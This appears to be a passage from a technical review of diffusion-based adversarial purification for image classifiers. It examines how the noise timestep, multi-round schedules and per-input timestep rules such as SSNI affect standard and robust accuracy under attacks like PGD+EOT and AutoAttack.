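Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) report a more consistent series of results in *Keep It Real*, but for purifiers that compress and rebuild the image instead of using diffusion, which they considered too computationally demanding to test at scale. The table shows robust accuracy on ImageNet for two compression models set to produce realistic images.

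| Purifier | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRIC | 39.00% | 21.10% | 6.40% |
| CRDR | 34.50% | 21.18% | 7.98% |

MRIC does better at the smallest budget and CRDR at the largest, so the better setting can depend on the budget. This evidence is only suggestive, because MRIC was tested against a single type of attack and CRDR against the most effective of several.

None of these results includes a new timestep sweep at the changed budget, so they don't show how far the timestep should move. A simple starting point is to keep the ratio of perturbation to noise constant. From t* = 0.1 at 8/255, this gives 0.05 at 4/255 and 0.19 at 16/255. This rule probably overstates the change, because it ignores that more noise also makes the label harder to recover. DiffPure chose a noise level only 1.3 times as high for ℓ∞ attacks as for ℓ2 attacks of size 0.5, although a full ℓ∞ perturbation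 is 3.5 times as long.

If more noise never lets the attacker flip more images, a timestep that is too large for the real attack budget loses at most the standard accuracy destroyed by the excess noise. In the sweep by Li and colleagues, that limit is 4.5 points between 100 and 150 steps. The loss from a timestep that is too small has no such limit, because the number of extra flips depends on the attacker's strength. A defender who expects frequent attacks but is unsure of the budget should therefore tune for the larger plausible one.

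### Attackers who assume a different timestep

Guided purifiers often run the forward process to 1,000 steps. Zhang and colleagues found that attacking them with gradients computed at that same timestep can be a poor choice. They kept the defence at 1,000 steps and let the attacker compute gradients as if the defence used fewer, which they call an asynchronous attack. Assuming fewer steps made the attack more successful.

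The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. DiffAP is their own purifier.

| Guided purifier | Defence 1,000, attacker assumes 1,000 | Defence 1,000, attacker assumes 100 | Defence 100, attacker assumes 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDMP | 80.27% | 45.12% | 47.07% |
| MimicDiffusion | 83.59% | 59.57% | 43.36% |
| DiffAP | 91.02% | 82.23% | 83.01% |

For GDMP, 1,000 steps looks 33 points better than 100 under the matched attack. That advantage disappears under the asynchronous attack, and 100 steps also has higher standard accuracy (95.51% vs. 83.01%). Tuning only against matched attacks would therefore have led to the wrong timestep. For MimicDiffusion, 1,000 steps remains better.

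The forward process probably explains this. After 1,000 steps on the linear schedule, the original image has been multiplied by less than 0.01, so almost no gradient reaches the input through the noised image. The purified image still resembles the input because of the guidance. Kassis and colleagues point out that earlier gradient code left out paths through the guidance, which made such defences look more secure than they were. An attacker who assumes 100 steps does get a usable gradient through the noised image.

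DiffPure scored 54.10% in both tests because it already used 100 steps, which made the two tests the same. The equal scores therefore don't show that it resists asynchronous attacks. Its score is higher than the 46.84% Lee and Kim reported, probably in part because Zhang and colleagues averaged only five noise draws. The other scores in the table may be too high for the same reason.

A mismatch can also weaken the attack. When Lee and Kim computed gradients with the deterministic reverse process and attacked the random one, or the other way round, the attack was 1.7 to 3.4 points less successful. For large timesteps, it is still worth attacking each candidate with gradients from several smaller assumed timesteps and keeping the lowest score. The extra attacks take relatively little compute if the attacker's reverse process is short.

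### Repeated attempts and majority votes

The rule for counting a success can also change the best timestep. Most evaluations purify the final attacked image once. To allow for repeated attempts, Wang and colleagues also used a stricter rule, which counts an image as robust only if the defence labels it correctly after every one of several purifications, typically ten. The table gives their DiffPure results at 4/255.

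| Attack | Average over single purifications | Correct every time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.98% | 76.56% |
| PGD+EOT | 69.80% | 41.02% |
| DiffHammer | 66.62% | 35.16% |

Even without an attack, the stricter rule lowers accuracy by 14 points, because some clean images are misclassified on an occasional draw. More noise makes these errors more common. The best timestep may therefore be smaller under the stricter rule, unless the extra noise at a larger timestep prevents enough attacks to compensate.

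Wang and colleagues estimate that, at 8/255, scoring a single purification overstates DiffPure's robustness against an attacker who gets ten submissions by 17.9 points. For 46.3% of images, the attack succeeded on some purification draws and failed on others. They argue that this variation also weakens PGD+EOT, which averages over all draws, so their own attack gives more weight to draws that share a weakness.

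Kassis and colleagues combined repeated purification with corrected gradients and reported robustness below 17.19%. They also found that AutoAttack with those gradients clearly outperformed earlier attacks, even when they scored only one purification. Lee and Kim's advice to prefer PGD+EOT over AutoAttack may therefore depend on how the attacker computes gradients.

A majority vote over several purified copies lets a defender use a larger timestep, because it cancels many of the errors that noise causes on clean images. In Lee and Kim's tests at 200 forward steps, 40 purifications raised standard accuracy by 8.17 points and left robust accuracy about the same. Kassis and colleagues found that voting restored part of the robustness against norm-bounded attacks. The timestep sweep should use the same decision rule as the deployed system, whether that is a vote or a single purification.

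### Choosing a timestep when the attack is unknown

Lee and Kim's objection to validation still holds for attacks that the defender didn't try. A partial answer is to tune against several attacks and choose the timestep whose worst score is highest:

t* = argmax over t of min over a of R(t, a)

where R(t, a) is robust accuracy at timestep t under attack a. If the attacker can pick a different attack for each image, R should instead be the share of images that survive every attack.

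Results in *TARO* (Wesego and Rooshenas, 2026) show how the rule can change a choice. The paper's purifier combines estimates made at a low and a high noise level, and a setting γ controls the weight of the low-noise estimate. The paper reports the following robust accuracies on CIFAR-10.

| γ | ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | ℓ2 budget 0.5 | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 85.93% | 63.40% | 74.7% | 63.4% |
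| 1.5 | 87.04% | 69.33% | 78.2% | 69.3% |
| 2.0 | 79.68% | 72.91% | 76.3% | 72.9% |
| 3.0 | 55.79% | 66.27% | 61.0% | 55.8% |

Choosing by average score gives 1.5, and choosing by worst score gives 2.0. A defender who tuned only against ℓ∞ attacks would also choose 1.5 and lose 3.6 points under ℓ2 attacks. Wesego and Rooshenas conclude that the setting has to suit the threat.

Their scores also show that an approximate gradient can still make a defense look much more robust than it is. At 8/255, the two-level purifier scored 88.27% against PGD+EOT with a one-step gradient approximation, but 71.09% against AutoAttack with gradients through the whole process. The second test used only 128 images, but sampling error can't explain a 17-point gap. The best γ could change under the more complete attack, just as the best timestep can.

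Taking the worst result from several attacks helps little if they all miss the same weaknesses. Räber and colleagues criticise Lee and Kim for testing their improved, multi-round defence only with the attack that had broken DiffPure, without designing new attacks for it. The criticism is partly fair. Lee and Kim tried six versions of the attacker's gradient, which gave scores from 55.82% to 62.73%, and reported the lowest, but all six were variants of the same attack. One safeguard is to leave a different kind of attack out of the sweep and run it only on the chosen timestep and its neighbours. If these timesteps rank differently under the new attack, the sweep has fitted the timestep to its own attacks.

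Some attacks aren't limited by the usual ℓ∞ or ℓ2 norm. Kassis and colleagues built smooth perturbations that spread over many neighbouring pixels and limited them by visual similarity instead. These reduced the robustness of diffusion purification to about 0%, even with a majority vote. Wesego and Rooshenas repeated the attack on a version of DiffPure and measured 0.0% robustness over three trials of 64 images each. If a purifier scores zero at every timestep, a sweep against that attack can't identify a useful timestep, and the defender needs a different defence.

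## Using several noise levels instead of one

A purifier can also use several noise levels. It can draw t* at random, purify the image in several rounds, or adjust the image gradually using a diffusion model at many noise levels. *NADD* instead adds much more noise than usual and corrects the output. All these methods have their own settings, and choosing most of those settings still means choosing a noise level.

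### Drawing the timestep at random

Nie and colleagues drew t* uniformly from an interval centred on 0.1 and attacked the purifier on CIFAR-10 using AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

| t* | σ | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1, fixed | 0.34 | 70.64 ± 0.39% |
| 0.085 to 0.115 | 0.29 to 0.39 | 72.14 ± 1.45% |
| 0.075 to 0.125 | 0.26 to 0.43 | 69.21 ± 2.74% |

These scores don't show a gain. The narrow interval scored 1.5 points higher than the fixed timestep, but the combined spread of the two scores, √(1.45² + 0.39²), is also 1.5 points. The wider interval scored 1.4 points lower than the fixed timestep.

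The spread grew sevenfold from the first row to the last. If every image had its own draw of t*, high and low draws would largely cancel out over hundreds of images. The growth suggests that many images shared a draw, so whole runs came out high or low.

A short argument shows what a random timestep can and can't do. Let a(t, δ) be the probability that the defence labels an image correctly at timestep t when the attacker adds δ. Then

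min over δ of E[a(t*, δ)] ≥ E[min over δ of a(t*, δ)]

where E is the average over draws of t*. On the left, the attacker has to choose one perturbation before the draw. On the right, the attacker knows each timestep and has a separate perturbation for it. Drawing t* at random is therefore never worse than the average of the fixed timesteps, though it can be worse than the best of them.

Choosing t* at random beats the average robust accuracy of the fixed timesteps only if perturbations that work at one timestep tend to fail at another. Timesteps of 0.085 and 0.115 are probably too similar for that. The most damaging perturbation also already varies from draw to draw because of the purifier's random noise, so a random t* adds little. Even a clear gain would have needed retesting, because the 2022 attack relied on adjoint gradients.

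### Purifying in several rounds

GDMP, the guided purifier discussed earlier, noises and denoises the image four times. Lee and Kim describe each round as 36 forward steps followed by 36 denoising steps. They then designed a purifier with eight rounds that adds more noise in the later rounds than in the early ones.

Adding up the steps is a poor way to compare such schedules with a single round, because the noise variance σ² grows roughly with the square of the timestep. It is better to add up the variances:

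V = σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σ_L²

where L is the number of rounds. The table gives V for pixels on [−1, 1] and the single round on the linear schedule that would add the same variance.

| Purifier | Forward steps in each round | Total steps | V | Equivalent single round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, CIFAR-10 | 100 | 100 | 0.12 | 100 steps |
| GDMP, CIFAR-10 | 4 × 36 | 144 | 0.07 | 76 steps |
| Lee and Kim, CIFAR-10 | 4 × 30, 2 × 50, 2 × 125 | 470 | 0.47 | 193 steps |
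| DiffPure, ImageNet | 150 | 150 | 0.27 | 150 steps |
| Lee and Kim, ImageNet | 4 × 30, 2 × 50, 2 × 200 | 620 | 1.15 | 272 steps |
| DiffPure, SVHN | 75 | 75 | 0.07 | 75 steps |
| Lee and Kim, SVHN | 4 × 30, 2 × 50, 2 × 80 | 380 | 0.26 | 147 steps |

GDMP takes more steps than DiffPure but adds less noise. Lee and Kim's schedules add about four times as much noise as DiffPure on all three datasets. The last two rounds contribute 77% of V on CIFAR-10 and 91% on ImageNet. A defender using this scheme therefore still has to choose one influential noise level, the one for the last two rounds. Lee and Kim used a different value for each dataset.

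#### Why several rounds can preserve the label

The full amount of noise is never present at once, because the reverse process removes the noise after each round. In the earlier two-peak example, with a perfect random reverse process, one round of 125 steps sends a clean +1 to the wrong peak 1.5% of the time. Two such rounds raise this to 2.9%, and the six smaller rounds of the CIFAR-10 schedule add almost nothing. A single round with the same total variance would send a clean +1 to the wrong peak 11% of the time.

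The example also suggests why the small rounds should come first. Suppose an attacker has moved the input from +1 to 0.7. A round of 30 steps returns it to +1 almost every time, so the later, noisier rounds start from a clean point. In Lee and Kim's experiments, using fewer forward steps in the first few rounds improved robustness, which fits this account. Real perturbations are harder to undo, though, especially those that turn one natural-looking image into another.

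#### Results of the eight-round schedule

Lee and Kim averaged ten runs of the eight-round purifier for each image and attacked it with PGD+EOT.

| Dataset and budget | DiffPure, standard | DiffPure, robust | Eight rounds, standard | Eight rounds, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 90.07% | 46.84% | 90.16% | 55.82% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 91.41% | 79.45% | 90.16% | 83.59% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 71.48% | 38.71% | 70.74% | 42.15% |
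| SVHN, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 97.85% | 34.30% | 95.55% | 49.65% |

The gain from using several noise levels is 9 points on CIFAR-10 for the ℓ∞ budget and 15 on SVHN. On ImageNet it is 3.4 points, although Lee and Kim report 4.34 in their text. The larger WideResNet-70-16 gained 5.8 points for the ℓ∞ budget but 0.8 for the ℓ2 budget, and the latter is within the variation between runs. Adversarially trained classifiers were still more accurate against ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, with accuracy of up to 69.97% and 60.90% respectively.

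These results don't isolate the effect of the rounds, because the new purifier also adds more noise and averages ten runs. The averaging probably explains why standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed so high. Lee and Kim's ImageNet test isolates it better by comparing one round with two, both with 200 forward steps. The second round raised robust accuracy from 19.84% to 25.00% and lowered standard accuracy from 64.80% to 59.06%. On CIFAR-10, with 100 forward steps per round, extra rounds also raised robust accuracy and lowered standard accuracy.

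Lee and Kim's single round of 200 steps on CIFAR-10 is the closest comparison at equal noise, adding slightly more variance than the eight rounds together. It reached 50.43% with the random reverse process, five points below the eight-round purifier. But it used only five denoising steps and no averaging, so the rounds may not account for the whole difference.

Memory limits kept the attacker from computing gradients through all eight rounds. The most successful attack approximated them with one round at each of the three noise levels, using 7 network calls instead of 470. A longer approximation with a second 125-step round was slightly less successful, leaving robust accuracy at 56.80%.

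These attacks used the defence's own noise levels, so Zollicoffer and colleagues overstate their objection that the attackers were unaware of the defence. Still, an attack through the complete process might lower the score.

The schedule is also slow. *NADD* reports that an ImageNet image takes 47 seconds on one H100 GPU with all 620 steps, compared with 4 seconds for DiffPure with 100. Averaging ten runs raises the number of network calls per image to 6,200.

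### Using many short rounds

LoRID, the purifier by Zollicoffer and colleagues, takes the idea further, with 10 to 40 rounds at very small timesteps in most of its settings. The case for it begins with a lower bound on the error after a single round:

E‖x̂ − x‖ ≥ MMSE(α / (1 − α)) − ‖ε_a‖

Here x is the clean image, x̂ the purified one and ε_a the attacker's perturbation. MMSE is the minimum mean squared error, the smallest that any denoiser can reach. It is a function of the signal-to-noise ratio, 1/σ². If the input follows a standard Gaussian distribution, as in Zollicoffer and colleagues' illustration, the MMSE is 1 − α. It is 0.10 at t* = 0.1, 0.34 at 0.2 and 0.92 at 0.5, where the best estimate is hardly better than guessing the average image.

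As stated, the theorem treats an average distance as if it were an average squared distance, so it isn't a usable numerical bound. Its main point still holds, because no denoiser can recover information that the noise has destroyed.

Zollicoffer and colleagues then compare one round of t steps with L rounds of t/L steps. For the looped version, they derive the upper bound

L · (MMSE at t/L + δ(t/L)) + ‖ε_a‖

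where δ(t/L) is the additional error of an imperfect network. Take 480 steps as an example. In the Gaussian case, the MMSE term is 0.90 for a single round and 0.14 for 24 rounds of 20 steps.

But the comparison holds the number of steps constant, not the amount of noise. The single round adds a variance of 9.4, and the 24 short rounds together add 0.14. If we hold the total variance V constant instead, the Gaussian term becomes

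V / (1 + V/L)

which rises with L. The bound therefore favours short rounds only because they add less noise, and gives no reason to prefer them at a given V. The network's own error also counts L times, which is a reason not to use too many rounds.

#### LoRID's settings and results

LoRID has two main settings, the number of steps per round and the number of rounds, which the paper gives as a pair such as (20, 24). Its pseudocode divides the first number by the second, but here that would leave no steps, so 20 must already be the number of steps per round.

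Zollicoffer and colleagues chose the pairs mainly to keep accuracy on clean images acceptable. They found that the settings with the best clean accuracy were less robust. The table gives their results against attackers who know the defence, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet.

| Dataset and classifier | Steps × rounds | Equivalent single round | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
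|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 20 × 24 | 111 steps | 84.20% | 54.14% or 59.14% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | 25 × 20 | 122 steps | 84.60% | 66.40% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | 10 × 40 | 83 steps | 86.90% | 59.20% |
| ImageNet, WideResNet-28-10 | 5 × 30 | 42 steps | 73.98% | 56.54% |

The first row has two scores because the paper's tables are inconsistent. The higher score matches the 12.26-point improvement over DiffPure reported in the text. On CIFAR-10, the attack was AutoAttack with exact gradients, which tends to be weaker than PGD+EOT against randomized purifiers. For ImageNet, the paper lists the attack as AutoAttack in one table and PGD+EOT in another, and the gradients came from a shortened reverse process.

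On CIFAR-10, the first setting adds only slightly more noise than DiffPure but runs the reverse process for 480 steps instead of 100. If the gain is real, the longer reverse process is a more likely cause than the extra noise. This would agree with Liu and Wei's finding that the reverse process removes most of the perturbation by itself. The extra rounds lower standard accuracy by about five points from DiffPure's 89.02%.

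The ImageNet score calls for more caution. Each round adds noise with a standard deviation between 3 and 4 brightness levels, while the attacker may change every colour value by 4. All 30 rounds together add a twelfth of DiffPure's noise variance, yet robust accuracy is 12 points higher than the paper's figure for DiffPure. Part of this advantage may come from a failed attack. Zollicoffer and colleagues list vanishing and exploding gradients among the obstacles to attacking diffusion purifiers, and these problems are probably severe when the attack runs through 30 rounds.

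The evidence for preserving labels is better than the evidence for robustness, because measuring standard accuracy doesn't require an attack. On the eyeglasses task for CelebA-HQ, 15 rounds of 100 steps kept 98.91% standard accuracy, whereas DiffPure's single round of 500 steps kept 93.77%. The 15 rounds also add much less noise, with a variance of 1.7 instead of 11.6. Robust accuracy was 97.80% compared with 90.63%, but it was measured only under BPDA+EOT.

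For attacks on the CIFAR-10 classifier alone, Zollicoffer and colleagues switched to 5 rounds of 39 steps and scored 88.39%. LoRID can also simplify the image with Tucker decomposition, a low-rank approximation, before the first round. This made little difference at an attack budget of 8/255, but at 32/255 it raised robust accuracy from 69.87% to 78.04%, also for attacks on the classifier alone and with slightly different rounds.

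### Optimising the image across noise levels

Zhang, Luo and Zhang (2023), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness via Score-Based Optimization*, replaced the reverse process with a search for a nearby image that the diffusion model considers natural. Their method, ScoreOpt, works as follows:

1. Start from the attacked image.
2. Draw a noise level σ from a chosen range, add that much noise to the current image and let the network estimate the clean image in one step.
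3. Move the current image a little to reduce its squared distance from that estimate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, between 3 and 20 times in the published settings.

The quantity to minimise is

‖D(x + σz) − x‖²

where D is the one-step denoiser and z is fresh Gaussian noise. A natural image should change little when the defence noises and denoises it, so a large distance is a sign that something is wrong with the image. With too many repetitions, however, the image drifts towards a typical image and loses its own content. An optional second term limits this drift by keeping the denoised image close to the denoised version of the input.

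Of the two variants, ScoreOpt-O adjusts the image itself, while ScoreOpt-N adjusts the noised copy and then denoises it. The table lists the noise levels that Zhang and colleagues chose for CIFAR-10, with the matching timesteps on the linear schedule in brackets.

| Attack | ScoreOpt-O | ScoreOpt-N |
|---|---|---|
| BPDA+EOT, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 0.40 to 0.60 (0.12 to 0.17) | 0.50 (0.145) |
| PGD on the classifier alone, ℓ∞ and ℓ2 | 0.15 to 0.35 (0.04 to 0.10) | 0.25 (0.073) |
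| PGD+EOT, ℓ∞ and ℓ2 | not used | 0.25 (0.073) |

ScoreOpt-N used a single fixed noise level in every case, so its main result, 67.68% robust and 95.02% standard accuracy under PGD+EOT with the ℓ∞ budget, doesn't depend on mixing levels. However, Zhang and colleagues doubled the noise level from PGD+EOT to BPDA+EOT for the same budget, while a real defender has to choose one setting without knowing which attack will come.

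Zhang and colleagues' tests show a familiar trade-off between standard and robust accuracy, although they consider the method insensitive to the choice of noise levels. Under BPDA+EOT, raising the lower end of ScoreOpt-O's range from 0.30 to 0.40, with the upper end at 0.60, lowered standard accuracy from 92.38% to 90.78% and raised robust accuracy from 81.05% to 82.85%. For ScoreOpt-N, both accuracies fell as the noise rose from 0.40 to 0.60, so 0.40 did better than the 0.50 used in the main results. BPDA is too weak an attack to show which noise level is best.

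The PGD+EOT attack ran for only 20 iterations and approximated the gradient through one denoising step. Zhang and colleagues compared this approximation with exact gradients and found almost identical success rates, but they tested it on a defence with a single optimisation step, while the defence in their main results took 20.

#### Combining a low and a high noise level

TARO, the purifier by Wesego and Rooshenas, uses two or three noise levels at every optimisation step. In the two-level version, the network denoises the current image once after a small amount of noise and once after a larger amount. The low-noise estimate, u_f, keeps fine detail but may also keep some of the perturbation. The high-noise estimate, u_c, loses more of both. TARO moves the image towards

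u_c + γ(u_f − u_c)

where the weight γ sets how much of the detail to restore. A γ above 1 goes beyond the low-noise estimate and exaggerates the difference between the two.

At γ = 1 the high-noise estimate cancels out, so the optimiser uses only one noise level per step. In the γ tests described earlier, adding the second level improved on this baseline by at most 1.1 points under ℓ∞ attacks, less than the variation between trials, but by up to 9.5 points under ℓ2 attacks.

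Adding a term that penalises disagreement between the two estimates helped even more. At γ = 1, where the second noise level has no other influence, it raised the ℓ2 score from 63.40% to 85.28%.

Using several noise levels still requires choosing a noise range. The lower of the two levels, t, falls from 0.25 to 0 over 20 steps for PGD+EOT and starts at 0.5 for BPDA+EOT. The higher level is √(2t), within set limits. Wesego and Rooshenas also tried 2t, which is about a third of √(2t) when t is 0.05. Robust accuracy was 89.05% with 2t and 88.27% with √(2t), so the exact spacing mattered little under this attack.

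#### Attacking a purifier that optimises

To compute the true gradient, an attacker must differentiate through the purifier's optimisation. Each optimisation step already uses a gradient, so the attack needs second derivatives, which a common software default leaves out. Wesego and Rooshenas corrected this omission in the evaluation of CLIPure, another purifier that uses optimisation, and the robust accuracy of its two versions fell from 91.1% and 88.0% to zero.

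Their AutoAttack test of TARO on 128 images, mentioned earlier, also covered ScoreOpt-O.

| Purifier | PGD+EOT, one-step gradients | AutoAttack, gradients through the whole optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| ScoreOpt-O | 64.96% | 74.22% |
| TARO, two levels | 88.27% | 71.09% |

Under the first attack, TARO leads by 23 points. Under the second, it trails by three points, which is less than the standard error of about four points for either score. Neither attack was stronger against both purifiers, so comparing the purifiers under only one attack would be misleading. When each purifier is judged by its lowest score, TARO leads by six points, which is too little to establish an advantage with so few images.

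TARO's ℓ2 score is another reason to doubt its 88.27% robust accuracy against the ℓ∞ attack. With the same one-step gradients, an ℓ2 attack with a budget of 0.5 reduced robust accuracy to 69.21%. A full ℓ∞ perturbation can be 3.5 times as long in ℓ2 norm, and DiffPure is much less robust to the ℓ∞ attack than to the ℓ2 attack. TARO scored higher against the ℓ∞ attack, which suggests that the attack missed perturbations that work.

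Wesego and Rooshenas scored higher (87.50%) under the more complete attack by adding a second network trained on adversarial perturbations. The earlier purifier that introduced this network scored 85.54% with one noise level. This two-point difference is within sampling error, so most of the benefit seems to come from the added network. The network also makes the defence depend on the attacks used to train it.

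### Adding more noise and correcting the result

*NADD* keeps a single forward process but makes it much noisier, then limits how far the output can move from the input. The purified image x̂ should satisfy the ring proximity condition:

κ_min < d(x̂, x₀) < κ_max

where x₀ is the image that the defence receives and d is a distance. The outer limit, κ_max, is there to protect the label, since a distant image is more likely to belong to another class. The inner limit, κ_min, is there because an attacked image lies close to a decision boundary. Its immediate surroundings include many images that the classifier would also get wrong, so the purified image should move some distance away.

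During the reverse process, a correction step steers the image into this ring, and a schedule controls the correction as denoising proceeds. The sampler also adds extra noise during this process to dilute the perturbation further.

The inner limit, κ_min, is the main difference from ordinary guidance. Guidance pulls the output towards the attacked input, which made GDMP much less robust in Lee and Kim's tests. A ring should avoid the worst of this if κ_min is large enough. The defender has to choose two distances as well as a noise level. The right distances should depend on the attack budget, because a larger perturbation takes the input further into the wrong class.

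NADD reached 44.23% robust accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, which the paper reports as 2.07 points above the previous best. That would put the previous best at 42.16%, almost the same as the 42.15% that Lee and Kim measured for their eight rounds with PGD+EOT. If that is the score it beat, the comparison favours NADD, because AutoAttack was weaker than PGD+EOT on every diffusion purifier that Lee and Kim tested with both. Two points is also only about one standard error on 512 images. The paper's other benchmark attacks include PGD, EOT and BPDA, and the lowest score under any of them would be a better basis for comparison than the AutoAttack score.

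According to the paper, extra noise helps because it misleads attackers who rely on estimates from the diffusion model. If so, part of the benefit comes from making the attack harder, not from removing the perturbation, and a better attack could eliminate that part. NADD is easier to test than longer purifiers because it needs only 29 denoising steps. That is few enough for an attacker to compute gradients through the whole process, so tests don't have to rely on a shortened copy of it.

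The small number of steps also makes NADD fast, at 1.08 seconds per ImageNet image on an H100, compared with 47 seconds for the eight rounds. The 29 steps are solver steps and don't specify a noise level as DiffPure's timestep of 150 does. NADD builds on the diffusion models of Karras and colleagues, in which σ equals t and the solver can cover any noise range in any number of steps. To reproduce the defence or compare it with another purifier, a practitioner needs the σ at which denoising starts.

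## Setting the timestep separately for each input

A fixed timestep adds the same amount of noise to clean and attacked images, although only the attacked ones need it. On CIFAR-10, a WideResNet-28-10 labels about 95% of clean images correctly without a defense and about 90% with DiffPure at 100 steps. A rule that added little noise to clean inputs and the usual amount to attacked ones could recover most of those five points without reducing robustness.

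Setting the timestep for each input requires a way to tell attacked images from natural ones. *Adversarial purification with Score-based generative models* (2021) suggested using the score norm, the length of the score vector that the network estimates for an image. Attacked images usually had larger norms than natural ones, so the paper set a threshold on the norm and used different amounts of noise above and below it.

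### Whether images have different best timesteps

*Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* introduced SSNI, a rule that sets t(x) for each image x on a continuous scale. The rule is based on the claim that the best timestep differs from image to image, which the paper illustrates with three CIFAR-10 examples. In one, the classifier labelled a dog "frog" after DiffPure at 100 steps, but "dog" after DiffPure at 60 steps.

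One run at each timestep can't show that 60 is better for this image. Suppose both timesteps give the right label in 80% of runs. A single run of each would then be right at 60 and wrong at 100 in 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% of cases, and the reverse would be just as common. In the tests by Wang and colleagues described earlier, at least one clean image in seven got the right label from DiffPure on some runs and the wrong one on others.

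Picking the best timestep for each image after the fact overstates the benefit of setting it per input. If five timesteps each give the right label 80% of the time, independently, at least one of them will be right for 99.97% of images, even though no timestep is better than any other. A sound test would purify each image perhaps 100 times at each timestep, use half of the runs to choose the best timestep for that image, and score it on the other half. The gain over the best fixed timestep would then be the most that any per-input rule could achieve.

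If the classifier already labels a clean image correctly, adding noise can only do harm, so the best timestep for that image is zero. A per-input rule is therefore useful mainly for treating clean and attacked inputs differently, and it works only as well as it can detect an attack.

### From a score norm to a timestep

SSNI computes t(x) before the purifier runs:

1. Add small amounts of noise to the image, at levels drawn between 0 and 20 steps of 1,000, and let a pretrained network estimate the score at each level.
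2. Average these score vectors and take the length of the average. The paper calls the averaged vector the expected perturbation score, or EPS.
3. Compare this length with the lengths for 5,000 clean images from the training data.
4. Convert the result into a timestep t(x), and purify the image with t(x) instead of t*.

The score norm indicates how far an image is from looking natural. The score at noise level t is

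s(x, t) = (√ᾱ(t) · x̂₀ − x) / (1 − ᾱ(t))

where x̂₀ is the average of the clean images that could have produced x, and ᾱ is the quantity that earlier sections call α. The numerator is the change a denoiser would make to the image, apart from the slight shrinking. On one batch of CIFAR-10 images, the norm rose steadily as the attack budget grew from 0 to 8/255.

SSNI averages over several levels because the denominator varies so much between them. On the linear schedule, it is 0.0001 at step 1 and about 0.006 at step 20, so the same change gives a norm 60 times as large at step 1. Averaging the vectors before taking the norm should also help, because the random noise partly cancels while the attacker's perturbation stays the same. When the paper used a single score norm instead, robust accuracy fell below that of the fixed timestep for all three purifiers tested.

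#### The linear rule

The simpler of the two conversions is

t(x) = t* · (‖EPS(x)‖ − ξ_min) / (ξ_max − ξ_min) + b

where ξ_min and ξ_max are the smallest and largest norms among the clean reference images and x itself. The fraction is always between 0 and 1. The bias b is a number of steps added to every timestep, so that a heavily perturbed image can receive more than t*.

This rule depends on the most extreme reference image. Suppose the clean norms run from 50 to 150, t* is 100 and b is 0. An input with a norm of 140 then gets 90 steps. If one of the 5,000 clean images had a norm of 300, the same input would get only 36. Any input with a norm above the clean range gets exactly t* + b steps, however far above it is.

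#### The sigmoid rule

The other conversion replaces the straight line with an S-shaped curve:

t(x) = (t* + b) / (1 + exp(−(‖EPS(x)‖ − μ) / τ))

Here μ is the mean norm of the clean reference images. The temperature τ controls how gradually the timestep rises with the norm, and the paper sets it to 20 because robust accuracy was highest at that value. The table gives worked examples for three inputs with made-up norms, assuming μ = 100 and t* = 100.

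| Norm of the input | Share of the maximum | t(x), b = 0 | σ, b = 0 | t(x), b = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.12 | 12 steps | 0.05 | 14 steps |
| 100 | 0.50 | 50 steps | 0.17 | 60 steps |
| 140 | 0.88 | 88 steps | 0.30 | 106 steps |

An average clean image gets half of the maximum timestep. The bias b multiplies every timestep by (t* + b)/t* rather than adding a constant to it. With b = 0, no input reaches t*, so even the most heavily perturbed images get less noise than they would under DiffPure.

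The bias therefore acts much like an ordinary timestep setting. In the paper's CIFAR-10 test of the sigmoid rule, raising b from 0 to 30 lowered standard accuracy from 94.34% to 92.97% and raised robust accuracy from 55.27% to 59.18%. On ImageNet, robust accuracy was highest at b = 50 and lower at 0 and 150.

### What SSNI gained

The SSNI paper added the sigmoid rule to three purifiers and attacked them with PGD+EOT on 512 images, with budgets of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of three runs. GDMP ran without its guidance.

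| Dataset and purifier | Standard, fixed t* | Standard, SSNI | Robust, fixed t* | Robust, SSNI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, DiffPure | 89.71 ± 0.72% | 93.29 ± 0.37% | 47.98 ± 0.64% | 48.63 ± 0.56% |
| CIFAR-10, GDMP | 92.45 ± 0.64% | 94.08 ± 0.33% | 36.72 ± 1.05% | 40.95 ± 0.65% |
| CIFAR-10, Lee and Kim's eight rounds | 90.10 ± 0.18% | 93.55 ± 0.55% | 56.05 ± 1.11% | 56.45 ± 0.28% |
| ImageNet, DiffPure | 68.23 ± 0.92% | 70.25 ± 0.56% | 30.34 ± 0.72% | 33.66 ± 1.04% |
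| ImageNet, GDMP | 74.22 ± 0.12% | 75.07 ± 0.18% | 0.39 ± 0.03% | 5.21 ± 0.24% |
| ImageNet, Lee and Kim's eight rounds | 70.18 ± 0.60% | 72.69 ± 0.80% | 42.45 ± 0.92% | 43.48 ± 0.25% |

All six gains in standard accuracy exceed the combined spread of the two scores. For DiffPure on CIFAR-10, the gain of 3.58 points is over four times the combined spread of 0.81. That gain is about two thirds of what a perfect detector could recover by leaving clean images unpurified.

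The gains in robust accuracy are less consistent. On CIFAR-10, DiffPure's gain of 0.65 points is within the combined spread of 0.85, and so is the gain of 0.40 points for the eight rounds. On ImageNet, DiffPure's gain of 3.32 points exceeds the spread of 1.26, but the eight rounds' gain of 1.03 points barely exceeds the spread of 0.95. Both gains for GDMP also exceed the spread. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread, and it leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of images.

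The pattern reversed on a Swin Transformer, a classifier with a different architecture. Standard accuracy with DiffPure rose by only 0.19 points, within the spread, while robust accuracy rose from 37.11% to 39.65%.

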